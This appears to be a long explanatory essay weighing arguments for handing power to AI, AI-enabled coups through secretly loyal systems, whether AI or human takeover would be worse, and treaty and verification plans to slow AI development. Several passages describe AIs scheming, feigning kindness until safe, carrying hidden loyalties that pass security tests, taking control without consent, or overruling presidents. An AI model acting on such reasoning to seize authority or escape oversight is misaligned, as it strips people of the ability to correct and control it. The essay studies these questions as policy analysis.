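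How easily people could reverse a handover therefore depends on how they prepare for it. For example, they could set a date on which the AI's authority ends unless they renew it, and rehearse running important services without it. Being able to change course would be well worth the trouble, although a government in the middle of a conflict with a rival's AI might not feel able to do either.

### Who could agree to it on everyone's behalf?

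No existing body could agree to a handover on behalf of the whole world. A company's board can let AI make the company's decisions but not the public's, and a government can give away only the powers its own citizens have lent it. Häggström criticizes Bostrom for ignoring whether people consent to the risk of building superintelligence. The same criticism applies to a handover, because people could reasonably refuse to be governed by an AI even if they were sure it was safe. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo expects heated political debate over whether, when and how to hand over control.

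Adelstein replies to this objection in an essay that Forethought published. He argues that on many plausible ethical views, a way of making decisions is desirable because it produces good decisions, whether or not everybody had a vote. The choices might affect billions of times more sentient beings than there are humans, so he thinks the harm of leaving people out could hardly outweigh the benefit of choosing better. He also suggests a compromise in which people keep the resources near Earth, so that they stay involved in the decisions they care about most.

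The first reply depends on the claim that AI would decide better, which is a separate dispute. Even if the claim is true, good judgement alone doesn't give anyone the right to rule. A brilliant economist has no right to seize the treasury, even if she would improve the budget. The compromise is more promising because people would have to give up less, but somebody would still have to agree to it on everyone's behalf.

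Supporters of a handover can also point out that refusing one imposes risks on people who never agreed to them. If a rival's superintelligence or an engineered disease were about to kill millions, a government that rejected the only AI able to stop it would also be choosing for everyone. Democracies already grant temporary special powers in emergencies, and they let central banks and courts make decisions that voters can't directly overrule. Legislatures can usually change these arrangements later, which is a large part of why they are acceptable.

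Voters could give an AI authority over a limited task until a set date. A permanent handover is much harder to justify, even after a worldwide referendum, because it would also bind people too young to vote and everyone born afterwards.

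## Would people or AI be safer holders of power?

Most of these objections rest on the assumption that people would govern reasonably well if they stayed in charge. Adelstein thinks people would waste nearly everything the future could offer. Davidson doubts that humanity as a whole will lose power, but fears that a handful of people will use obedient AI to take power from everyone else. If either is right, keeping AI under human control is less safe than it sounds.

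### The case for morally reflective AIs

In his June 2026 essay, written as Bentham's Bulldog, Adelstein argues that AIs could make better decisions than people because they could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster. Human character comes from evolution, which was not aimed at morality, whereas developers can train an AI to be compassionate and honest from the start, so he sees little limit on how good it could become. A superintelligence might also answer questions too hard for people, such as how to divide the resources of space without wasting them on competition, and it could respond to threats that develop faster than anyone can think. He suspects he would already prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents, if Claude were coherent enough to hold the office.

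Adelstein wants these AIs to think hard about ethics and change their values when they find good arguments. He would worry about an AI that preserved today's values, because he doubts that ours is the first society to avoid terrible moral errors. For example, almost all sentient beings are wild animals, but most people have never considered whether these animals' suffering matters. He expects nearly all future sentient beings to be digital minds (conscious software) and fears that people would neglect them too.

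Before AIs take over most critical decisions, he would require six things:

- **Alignment.** There is strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming. They might have behaved well in important situations where they could have misbehaved, or researchers might have examined their motives directly.
- **Philosophical aptitude.** They want to find moral truths and sometimes reach views that people don't hold. Professional philosophers could judge whether they surpass the best humans.
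- **No lock-in.** They remain willing to revise their values and don't try to make their current ones permanent.
- **Coherence.** Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons, unlike those of current models.
- **Intelligence.** They are clever enough for the decisions they receive, and vastly cleverer than people before they receive most of them.
- **Testing.** They have made good low-stakes decisions, and people have then made high-stakes decisions in consultation with them for a while.

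The third and fourth conditions are hard to satisfy together. The AIs have to be stable enough for people to know what they are appointing, but the AIs may later reason their way to values that nobody would have appointed them to pursue.

Adelstein also considers leaving people in charge with AI advisers, which he compares to giving a beginner a veto over the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. He adds that people would probably ignore the advice they needed most, since the moral errors that survive are the ones people least want to correct. This second argument is stronger than the chess comparison. A beginner's veto can only do harm because chess players agree on what counts as winning, whereas citizens disagree about what a government is for, and a veto protects them against a ruler whose aims they reject.

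The handover could happen gradually. One route he favours is to give digital minds political rights, after which they might outnumber people so heavily that their votes decided nearly everything. People would keep "unfettered control over the solar system" and a large share of other resources, and AIs would decide how to use the rest of the universe. He thinks this would satisfy most people, who care little about distant galaxies, unless the AIs did something horrifying there. But the AIs would be far stronger than people, who would keep the solar system only as long as the AIs chose to honour the agreement.

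### How much would people waste?

The case for taking such a risk depends on how bad the alternative is. Adelstein describes three possible futures and guesses how much each is worth compared with the one before it:

| Future | What happens | Value, if the best is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | AIs find the right values and organise the world around them | 100 |
| Compromise | AIs organise the world around a compromise between reasonable values | Below 10 |
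| Unguided | Nobody organises the world around any particular values, much as today | Below 1 |

He expects human rule to produce the third. The values fall so steeply because two reasonable moral theories can disagree completely about how to use the same resources. Totalism says that the best world has the most total welfare. Critical-level theories say that an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above some threshold. Suppose that the threshold is 10 and that the available resources could support either a million very happy people or a billion barely happy ones:

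| World | Welfare per person | Score under totalism | Score under a critical-level theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million people | 100 | 100 million | 90 million |
| 1 billion people | 5 | 5 billion | −5 billion |

A totalist thinks the smaller world achieves only 2% of what was possible, while a critical-level theorist thinks the larger one is a disaster. If one theory is true and people follow the other, they lose almost everything, and Adelstein doubts they would try very hard to find out which is true.

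He calls these figures "my guess". They develop an idea in Forethought's essay series *Better Futures*, which includes an illustrative calculation. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and a surviving civilisation achieves 10% of what it could, eliminating the risk of extinction adds 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible future. Making every surviving civilisation ideal adds 80% × 90%, or 72%. The second improvement is 36 times larger, but only because of the assumption that survivors achieve 10%.

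Adelstein's conclusion is just as sensitive to the values assigned to each outcome. If a successful handover is worth 100, a failed one is worth nothing, and permanent human rule is worth 1, people should prefer a handover with any chance of success above 1%. If human rule is worth 50, the chance has to be above 50%. A failed handover could also be worse than nothing, for instance if the AIs created suffering on a huge scale.

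Even on his own figures, people shouldn't hurry to hand over control. A handover in 200 years with a 90% chance of success is far better than one next year with a 10% chance, provided that people survive until then and are still willing. This is why he can think so little of human rule and still set such demanding conditions for a handover.

The philosopher Will MacAskill, a senior research fellow at Forethought, told Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, about two ideas that make the case for a handover less urgent. One is a theory that each extra copy of the same kind of life adds less value than the last. If that is right, a varied future under human rule might achieve far more than 1% of the possible value, even if nobody tried to fill the universe with happy minds. The other is that people know too little about the ideal future to aim for it directly. MacAskill would instead aim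 for "viatopia", a state from which society can steer itself towards something good. He compares this to the American Constitutional Convention, which settled how to make decisions and left room for later experiments.

### Can anyone tell whether an AI is good at philosophy?

The computer scientist Wei Dai has long worried that people don't understand how philosophical reasoning works, so they may be unable to build AIs that do it well or notice when AIs do it badly. MacAskill, for example, says that ChatGPT helped him enormously to formalise the mathematics of his theory. But he can't tell from a valid derivation whether the theory is true.

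Adelstein takes up this problem in a sequel, *Can AI do philosophy?*, where he gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He thinks current models are better at philosophy than most undergraduates but worse than PhD students. His main reason for optimism is that people know many things they can't verify, such as that the universe wasn't created five minutes ago with false evidence of its age. Evolution didn't select people for getting such questions right, so a general ability to reason seems to have been enough, and superintelligent AIs should have more of it.

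He describes two ways to go further. In the first, human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. Recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it, so this could yield AIs somewhat better at philosophy than their graders. Those AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. This resembles Clymer's chain of AIs that train their successors, and it has the same weakness, which is that an AI can pass on its mistakes. Adelstein also notes that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well, in which case better reasoning would never settle which is right.

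Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, who interviewed him, also doubts that the grading would work well enough. Another danger discussed in the interview is that graders will mark down conclusions that seem weird to people. Radical moral improvements usually seemed weird at first, so grading this way could produce AIs that are very skilled at defending conventional opinions.

The second proposal, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is that developers would train several superintelligences to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or to simple theories. The developers would test each one in mathematics, science and forecasting, where people can check the results, and then trust the most accurate one on philosophical questions.

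The weakness is that success at forecasting may not carry over to ethics. Suppose two AIs forecast equally well, but one has the intuition that any happy life makes the world better and the other that only very happy lives do. We can't use a forecasting test to decide which intuition to trust. Adelstein would look for conclusions that several methods support. This is sensible, but AIs that learned from the same human writing might agree because they share its errors. Shulman's plan also starts with several superintelligences that answer honestly, so it can't help anyone decide whether to build the first one.

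Adelstein thinks that even if AIs can't solve ethics, "some upgraded version of Claude" would make better decisions than people do. People could partly test this more modest claim by comparing the results of the AI's decisions with the results of their own.

### What if there are no moral facts?

If there are no moral truths to discover, as many philosophers think, Adelstein wants AIs to act as a parliament of the views that people would hold after ideal reflection. If half of them would become totalists, 30% would hold that only effects on particular people matter, and 20% would accept a critical-level theory, each view would get that share of the seats. He expects the compromise to be "far better than the human-run default" by the standards of every reasonable view.

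That isn't guaranteed. If the parliament in the earlier example gave half of the resources to each kind of world, the total score would be 2.55 billion under totalism, about half of the maximum. Under the critical-level theory it would be about −2.5 billion, much worse than an empty universe. Negotiators could look for something both sides like, such as a large population with welfare just above 10. But how much each side gave up would depend on the seats, the voting rules and what happens if they fail to agree, and there is no neutral theory of what these should be.

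Readers of the essay on Forethought's site raised similar problems. One asked an AI to criticise it, and the AI's list of flaws included the lack of a neutral way to average moral theories. Another reader doubted that AIs would have enough information about what people value. He said that people kept telling him why he had voted for Brexit and were always wrong, and he couldn't see how even a superintelligence would infer his reasons from his vote.

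### Acting on what people would want

If AIs are to serve the values people would reach after reflection, someone has to define what counts as reflection. The best-known answer is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Suppose you ask for a glass of water without knowing that it contains poison. A good assistant would refuse to pour it, because you wouldn't want it if you knew. Yudkowsky's proposal extends this reasoning to everyone alive and to every kind of mistake, including mistakes about what kind of person to be.

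He and Soares explain the current version in *Aligned to whom?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The AI would first work out what people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act where those wishes converge. Where people would still disagree fundamentally, it would look for shared principles for handling disagreement. It would need to solve only enough of the problems in human life to make a catastrophe unlikely.

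Yudkowsky and Soares would include all living humans, mainly because people with very different views could agree on that. Animals and future people would count to the extent that living people care about them, or would after reflection. Adelstein leans towards telling AIs to do whatever is objectively good, but expects much the same result.

The result might be alien to the people it is supposed to serve. If you learn that a drink is poisoned, you change your plan, but you still want to stay alive. Moral reflection could change what you want most, and then it's less clear why you should care now what you would choose after reflecting. An environmentalist, for example, might care about forests and not want to pursue whatever turned out to matter more.

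Adelstein answers that values will drift over long periods anyway, towards whatever spreads best unless somebody guides them. He says the only way to prevent drift is to lock in present values, which he thinks would be terrible. He also argues that if you know you would want something after thinking more carefully, you already have a reason to want it.

But people who change their own minds can object, experiment and turn back. An AI that worked out where they would end up and took them there immediately would deprive them of those chances, even if it was right about the destination. One of his readers pointed out that if true morality differs a lot from human values, an AI that followed it would be misaligned by the usual definition, and might have a reason to take control without anyone's consent.

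Yudkowsky and Soares don't want to settle any of this now. They call the question of what to do with a safe superintelligence "a trap" because it encourages people to see superintelligence as a prize and race for it. They think a superintelligence built today would take over the planet rather than belong to whoever built it.

### Coups without soldiers

The question of whose values an AI serves becomes more urgent if developers do learn to control it. Davidson and two colleagues argued in their 2025 report *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Human accomplices might refuse or inform on the plotters, and the report describes three ways in which AI could remove that protection:

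- **Replacing people.** A head of state or military commander could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. He might do much of this openly, since the replacements would be cheaper and better at the job.
- **Secret loyalties.** The leaders of an AI project could train systems that pass every security test but secretly serve them. For example, an army might buy autonomous robots that later carry out a coup. If AIs were designing their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.
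- **Exclusive access.** Senior people at a company or in government could keep the most capable systems to themselves. They would then have better weapons research, strategy, hacking and persuasion than anybody trying to stop them.

AI models already have some of the abilities that would make exclusive access to them dangerous. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview of the problem, cites a British government study in which AI models were more persuasive in ordinary conversations than expert canvassers.

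Davidson and his colleagues want AI developers to set rules against using AI for a coup and enforce them on everyone, including executives. They also want developers to audit their systems for secret loyalties and give several independent groups access to the most capable ones. They think governments should decide in advance how officials may use advanced AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy the AI for critical systems from several suppliers.

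A calculation shows why the last measure could help. Suppose that plotters need most of an army's AI systems, and that each supplier's systems have a 10% chance of containing a secret loyalty. With one supplier, the chance that plotters could use the army's systems is 10%. With three equal suppliers, at least two would have to be compromised, and the chance of that is 2.8% if the suppliers are independent. Dividing the systems doesn't help if all three suppliers built theirs on the same compromised model, or if one president can lawfully command all the systems.

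Adelstein makes a similar proposal for handovers, in which AIs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would all have to agree on a plan, and investigators would check for collusion. A critic of his essay replied that plotters would have to manipulate only a few models. Whoever controls an AI's training can rewrite it, however wise it was at the start, in a way that nobody can rewrite a human official's mind. The critic expects that somebody would eventually capture an AI that ran everything. This is a serious objection to a permanent handover, and changing the AI's initial character can't fully answer it.

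MacAskill applies the argument about independence to countries. Any single democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian, but several are unlikely to do so together. He therefore thinks that if somebody has to build superintelligence, a group of democracies would be safer than the United States alone. Such a group would also be less likely to write rules making the AI loyal to one head of state.

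An AI that follows rules against coups must sometimes refuse orders, which conflicts with making it corrigible. MacAskill describes a range of possible AIs, from one that obeys any order, however harmful, to one that has its own goals and helps only when it likes. He favours something in between, an AI that has concern for others and perhaps a broad, uncontroversial idea of a good outcome, but doesn't promote a particular moral theory. An AI that refused to help with a coup but still let its overseers retrain it would fit this description. But if the overseers were the plotters, they could retrain it to stop refusing, so somebody outside the company would have to be able to see and block such a change.

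A coup could also put an AI in charge by accident. As a commenter on the coups report pointed out, a plotter must trust AIs to seize power for him and can't easily ask other people to watch the AIs. That makes it much easier for a misaligned AI to take power for itself. People who fear misaligned AI therefore have good reason to prevent human coups, even if they would prefer a human dictator to an AI.

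### Which takeover would be worse?

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. He first compares the average AI with the average person. Today's models seem more patient, honest and selfless than people, which he attributes to their training. People often gain by being selfish, but developers mostly reward AIs for good behaviour and can watch them much more closely than anyone can watch a person.

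But an AI that has seized power is unlikely to be average, because its takeover means that its developers failed at something important. Davidson also thinks that AI values are harder to predict than human ones, so the worst AIs could be much worse than the worst people. Suppose that, on a scale where higher is better, people's values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AIs' values average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. If only those who score below −1 would seize power, the average human usurper would score about −1.5 and the average AI usurper about −2.8, so an AI takeover would be worse even though AIs are better on average.

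Davidson thinks this picture is too pessimistic about AI. Whether someone seizes power depends less on their long-term goals than on whether they respect the law and other people's freedom. Developers might make an AI care about human welfare but fail to make it accept human control. In the example, if willingness to seize power were unrelated to the score, the average AI usurper would score 1.

One worry about human usurpers is that people who try to seize absolute power are more likely to be narcissists or psychopaths, and that they may want revenge or enjoy cruelty, which is less likely for an AI. MacAskill agrees about the kind of person who rises to the top, citing Stalin, Hitler and Mao. He adds that supreme rulers are less likely to improve their values, because nobody can safely contradict them.

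Davidson's note also contains the best reason to doubt his conclusion. Developers will increasingly train AIs on automated tasks, such as writing software, that reward success regardless of kindness. AIs trained this way might use the future for something of almost no value to people. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, develops this point in the comments on the note's LessWrong version, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. He thinks Davidson is right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard, because the difficulty affects both how likely an AI is to take over and how bad its values would be if it did. He expects the new training methods to make alignment hard.

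Other commenters argued about extinction. One said that almost no human ruler would want everyone dead, since most of what people want, such as being loved or feared, involves other people, and that a human ruler would also leave some chance of a better regime later. Another replied that past conquerors needed other people's help, while a dictator with advanced AI could replace his subjects with AIs who were funnier, more attractive and harder working. A third thought that a dictator would ruin whatever he could see and ignore the rest, so people in distant galaxies might live quite well.

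Greenblatt is more pessimistic about AI takeover than Davidson. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he writes that a takeover by misaligned AIs would probably make the future "much less good", whether or not it killed everyone. By "misaligned" he means AIs that go egregiously against their developers' intentions, so he is judging a worse case than a kind but disobedient AI.

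Much of the disagreement comes from people imagining different kinds of AI in power. A slightly more ambitious Claude compares well with Stalin. But Stalin at least needed people, so he may look better than an AI that learned to pursue reward by any means and pretended to be kind until it was safe to stop. We can't infer from Claude's good behaviour today which kind of AI would take over.

### How the comparison changes people's plans

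The answer affects how many organisations people want to build superintelligence. Suppose that with several competing developers there is a 30% chance of AI takeover, a 10% chance of dictatorship and a 60% chance that many people go on sharing power. A single government project could afford to be more careful, which reduces the chance of AI takeover to 20%. But it puts so much power in one place that the chance of dictatorship rises to 30%, leaving a 50% chance of shared power. If shared power is worth 100 and AI takeover is worth 20, the better choice depends on how bad a dictatorship would be:

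| Value of dictatorship | Several developers | One government project |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 68 | 60 |
| 60 | 72 | 72 |
| 90 | 75 | 81 |

The single project cuts the risk of AI takeover by a third, so someone who thinks a dictator would be nearly as good as shared power should support it, but someone who considers dictatorship as bad as AI takeover should still oppose it. MacAskill says many people who worry about existential risk favour intense concentration of power because fewer groups could then make a fatal mistake. He finds this view reasonable but disagrees.

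Whether people are more afraid of a dictator or of misaligned AI also affects how obedient they want AI to be. Those who mainly fear misaligned AI have reason to want obedience and to accept that somebody will be giving the orders, while those who mainly fear a dictator have reason to give AIs some values of their own, which brings them closer to Adelstein. One of Davidson's readers, who has worried about AI for a long time, reported muttering "Claude for President" when frustrated with the government. He imagined a guardian AI with a fixed term of office, after which people could choose a different model or end the arrangement.

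Whether people or AI would be safer holders of power also affects whether alignment research is worth doing. One reader argued that a researcher should compare the average world in which people control AI with the average world in which AI does, and was unsure which was better. Another replied that a little more research matters mainly when developers narrowly succeed or narrowly fail, and that an AI they narrowly failed to align would probably keep some human values, so success would gain less than it seems. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the comparison for now, because they think nobody can yet build a superintelligence that obeys anyone.

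Many people fear both outcomes. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours rates AI takeover as its top problem, and its *Extreme power concentration* puts the seizure of power by people using AI among the most pressing. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo and his colleagues want to delay superintelligence and spread the power of AI widely while people solve alignment. Their plan needs both parts because delay alone might give a would-be dictator more time to prepare, and spreading powerful AI before anyone can align it might give a misaligned system more opportunities to take over.

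People on both sides can still agree to protect AI models from theft. A reader of Davidson's note described a company that doesn't let its models do AI research because it doesn't trust them, but fails to secure them. Anyone who then stole a model would be able and willing to break into a large company or the American government. The reader thought a superintelligence controlled by such a thief would probably be worse than one that had taken over by itself.

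## Can the race be slowed by agreement?

People who disagree about whether humans or AIs should end up in charge can still agree that nobody should have to decide in a hurry. Three detailed proposals would give people more time to decide. Amodei wants American law to slow AI companies down, with help from other democracies and, if possible, China. The AI Futures Project's Plan A is a deal in which the United States and China hold AI at the level of top human experts and postpone superintelligence until 2040. MIRI's technical governance team has drafted a treaty that would stop the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project calls a halt of this kind Plan S.

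| | Amodei's pacing | Plan A | MIRI's draft treaty (Plan S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Use of new models for AI research, and models that pose an unacceptable risk | How capable AI may become, under a ceiling that rises over time | The size of training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence |
| Who enforces it | The American government, with outside evaluators inside companies | Each government regulates its own companies, and the others inspect | A coalition led by the United States and China |
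| How long it lasts | 60 to 90 days for each new model, or longer if an agency decides | Until about 2040, or longer if nobody has solved alignment | Until development is safe, potentially decades |
| Does it end in a handover? | Not part of the proposal | Yes, around 2040 | Left open |

### Slowing down without stopping

In September 2026, Amodei set out three steps, none of which involves halting training. First, every frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, so that the evaluators could check its safety practices and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He says some of these would be legally difficult without government support. Third, democratic governments would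 try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

His November essay turns these ideas into principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed testers would also examine the models. The government could block a release, a training run or a company's own use of a model if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Internal use matters because a company can use a model to help build its successor without ever releasing it.

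If companies had to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors, at most four to six generations a year could build on one another, no matter how quickly each worked. But the rule would apply only to significantly more capable models, so a company could get around it by making many small improvements. The AI Futures Project estimates that even without that loophole, the rule would slow the race by only a few months.

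Lifland supports the evaluators, the testing and the power to block models. He expects officials to face disputed judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is immature, but he would still trust them over the companies. He disagrees with Amodei about what to limit. Amodei would block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security, while the AI Futures Project would cap the computing power that companies use for research. Kokotajlo gives the example of a rule that reserves 80% of a company's computing power for serving customers and leaves 20% for research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than judge a safety argument, although a company with better algorithms would get more out of its 20%.

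According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than the federal ones, and thinks a company that obeys the rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Both measures would help if the federal agency turned out to be weak.

### How Plan A works

In the scenario *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments make their deal in 2029, about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. The AI Futures Project presents this as a recommendation and not a prediction. Kokotajlo described its four principles to Rodriguez:

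- **Buy time.** Countries prevent AI from rapidly improving itself. Research continues, but at a more ordinary pace.
- **Make research transparent.** Companies publish how they train their models and what happens on their research computers. Conversations with customers stay private.
- **Spread AI widely.** Other companies and countries catch up with the leaders, so that no small group controls the only army of brilliant AIs. Kokotajlo thinks this would follow from the first two principles.
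- **Keep progress reversible.** If the deal collapses, countries destroy the data centres built since it began, which would otherwise speed up a new race.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some writing to the new scenario, explains the schedule in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Existing companies keep training models without a global regulator, but both governments raise a shared limit on capability at the same time. In the mid-2030s they pause at the level of the best human experts. The companies keep these AIs in data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor everything these AIs do, and people investigate whatever looks suspicious.

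Billions of these AIs then work on alignment, and if they don't solve it, the pause can continue indefinitely. It wouldn't feel like a pause to most people, because in the scenario the economy grows by about 85% in a year in the early 2030s. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs, and a "citizens' dividend" replaces lost wages.

Plan A does end in a handover. Once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, the AIs take over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, which includes control of nuclear weapons. Presidents still set policy, but an AI would refuse to launch missiles for someone attempting a coup. This is meant to remove the dangers of a long pause, such as war or a broken agreement. The AIs could then take until 2100 to develop superintelligence if they needed to, though in the scenario they begin soon afterwards. People would hand over only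 a few decisions, but they would have to trust the AIs almost completely, because AIs that control the missiles could overrule a president on anything else.

The authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5% to 20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo expects about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". The chance of getting the deal and avoiding catastrophe is therefore about 4% to 17%. He still recommends Plan A because he considers the alternatives worse, and thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. If the risk without a deal is 50%, each percentage point added to the chance of Plan A lowers the overall risk by about a third of a point. Even a political campaign that will probably fail could therefore reduce the risk substantially.

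### How would each country know that the other was complying?

Plan A assumes that both governments will cheat if they can. Verification starts with chips because, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out, computing power is measurable and only a few companies have enough of it. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare to one another. Only a handful of companies and factories design and make the chips, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory. Sales records would help find most of the old ones. Alexander reports an estimate that the two governments could account for 98.5% of existing chips. They would move these chips into licensed data centres open to each other's auditors.

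Under Plan A, the auditors must also determine whether the chips are running an existing model or training a new one. Network traffic can help distinguish the two, because training usually makes groups of chips exchange enormous updates, whereas answering questions mostly involves sending text. If a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each stored in one byte, and inspectors limit each rack of chips to sending 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update would take about 28 hours.

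A cheat could compress the updates or send them less often. Inspectors could make this harder by regularly erasing the chips' memory, or they could record the chips' inputs and outputs and recompute a random sample. If they recomputed one output in a thousand, someone who faked 1,000 outputs would have a 37% chance of escaping detection, and someone who faked 5,000 would have less than a 1% chance. It is difficult to do this without exposing companies' secrets or customers' conversations.

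The first equipment would cost several billion dollars. It would later add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion site. Companies already spend far more than that to stay ahead.

The equipment isn't ready, however. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers working on it, and Alexander thinks they need another year or two. In one early test, erasing a single rack reportedly took about 24 hours. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With better tools, the data centres could be turned back on. Some checks could begin immediately, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*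 (2025) describes inspectors counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. A pause is therefore possible without the missing technology, though more expensive.

### A halt that could last for decades

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much stricter limits. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is below the roughly 4 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. People could keep using existing AI, and companies could still develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

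Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored site. If each chip performed about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would need two years to reach the banned amount of training.

That protection would weaken if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in just over four years a run at the lower threshold could achieve what a run at the upper threshold achieves now. They would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

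The United States and China would run the agreement through a joint council and press other countries to join. They would start with diplomacy and sanctions against any government that broke the rules or refused to join, and could then disrupt its AI projects by other means. Leaders might end the halt once alignment researchers had years of success and broadly agreed on what works, and a cautious, globally monitored project was ready to continue. They might also want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power first.

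Scher and colleagues disagree with Plan A's supporters mainly about how long any agreement can last. Alexander points out that the nuclear deal with Iran survived barely two years, although the START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades. He also worries about hidden chips, cheaper training and dangers unrelated to AI. On this view, if an agreement is likely to fail eventually, people should use the time it gives them to make progress. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might not be enough. They add that leaders who have prepared for a long halt can always shorten it.

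They also want to stop before anyone builds AIs that can automate AI research, while Plan A depends on building and using such AIs. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains new ones, which is much more intrusive. But they wrote this in November 2025, and AI now does so much of the leading companies' research that governments may already need some of those controls.

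They acknowledge that their proposal has major drawbacks. People would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers to track chips and researchers. They answer the last objection by arguing that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence built by a private company.

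### Would slowing down at home be enough?

Amodei and the AI Futures Project both want to regulate American companies, and both want talks with China. They disagree about how much the United States can improve safety on its own. Lifland thinks Amodei would settle for a domestic slowdown, which may be unfair, since Amodei's September plan includes coordination with China. But Amodei's November essay says little about international agreements, which Lifland considers essential. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

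That estimate could be too low if Chinese companies depend heavily on copying. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because slowing American research would slow Chinese research too. Amodei would combine talks with strict export controls on chips. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also thinks America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Kokotajlo and Amodei are close on this point, and the first year of their plans might look much the same.

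They disagree more sharply about stopping. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. The two countries would then negotiate either Plan A or Plan S. If the talks failed and China's government was determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down. The AI Futures Project calls this Plan B.

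Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is a stronger argument against a long pause by one country than against a pause that both countries can verify. Whether a pause is feasible depends mostly on politics. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to one. But what is politically possible can change quickly. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's call for pacing on the day he published it. This supports Lifland only in part, because agreeing to slow down is much easier than agreeing to stop.

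### Objections to Plan A

Publishing all AI research would mean publishing its dangerous parts. Someone could use a new method to strengthen models people have already downloaded, and nobody could make the method secret again. In one difficult case in the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way in 2031 for AIs to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the president and Xi Jinping bargain and threaten each other until both countries ban it. Transparency lets the Americans notice the danger early, but the authors concede that the discovery would be "a huge gift" to any secret project.

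Kokotajlo replies that transparency improves safety research and lets the public see what values companies train into their AIs. The AI Futures Project also estimates that a secret project with the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to become a decisive threat. But if the compute needed for training kept falling to a third each year, in under four years those chips could train anything that all of today's chips can train now. The estimate of more than a decade therefore holds only if algorithms improve more slowly than that, or if there is a large gap between training one strong model and having enough chips to improve it rapidly.

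Under what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine, each country would build some of its newest data centres where the other could destroy them. This is supposed to prevent either country from gaining by restarting the race with stored-up computing power. A critic objects in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that it would also let each country cripple the other's economy for unrelated reasons. China might do so if it depended less on AI than the United States did. Breaches would also be harder to identify than a missile launch, which radar can detect, because the experts judging whether a rival's AI was improving too fast would disagree.

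Plan S would have a similar problem if factories kept producing more and better chips during the halt. Some readers would rather shrink chip production and ban research on faster chips. Scher and colleagues concede that if countries dismantled their chips and factories, a cheater might need a decade to rebuild them. They would still keep the chips so that people could keep using today's AI, and because they expect strong inspections to be enough.

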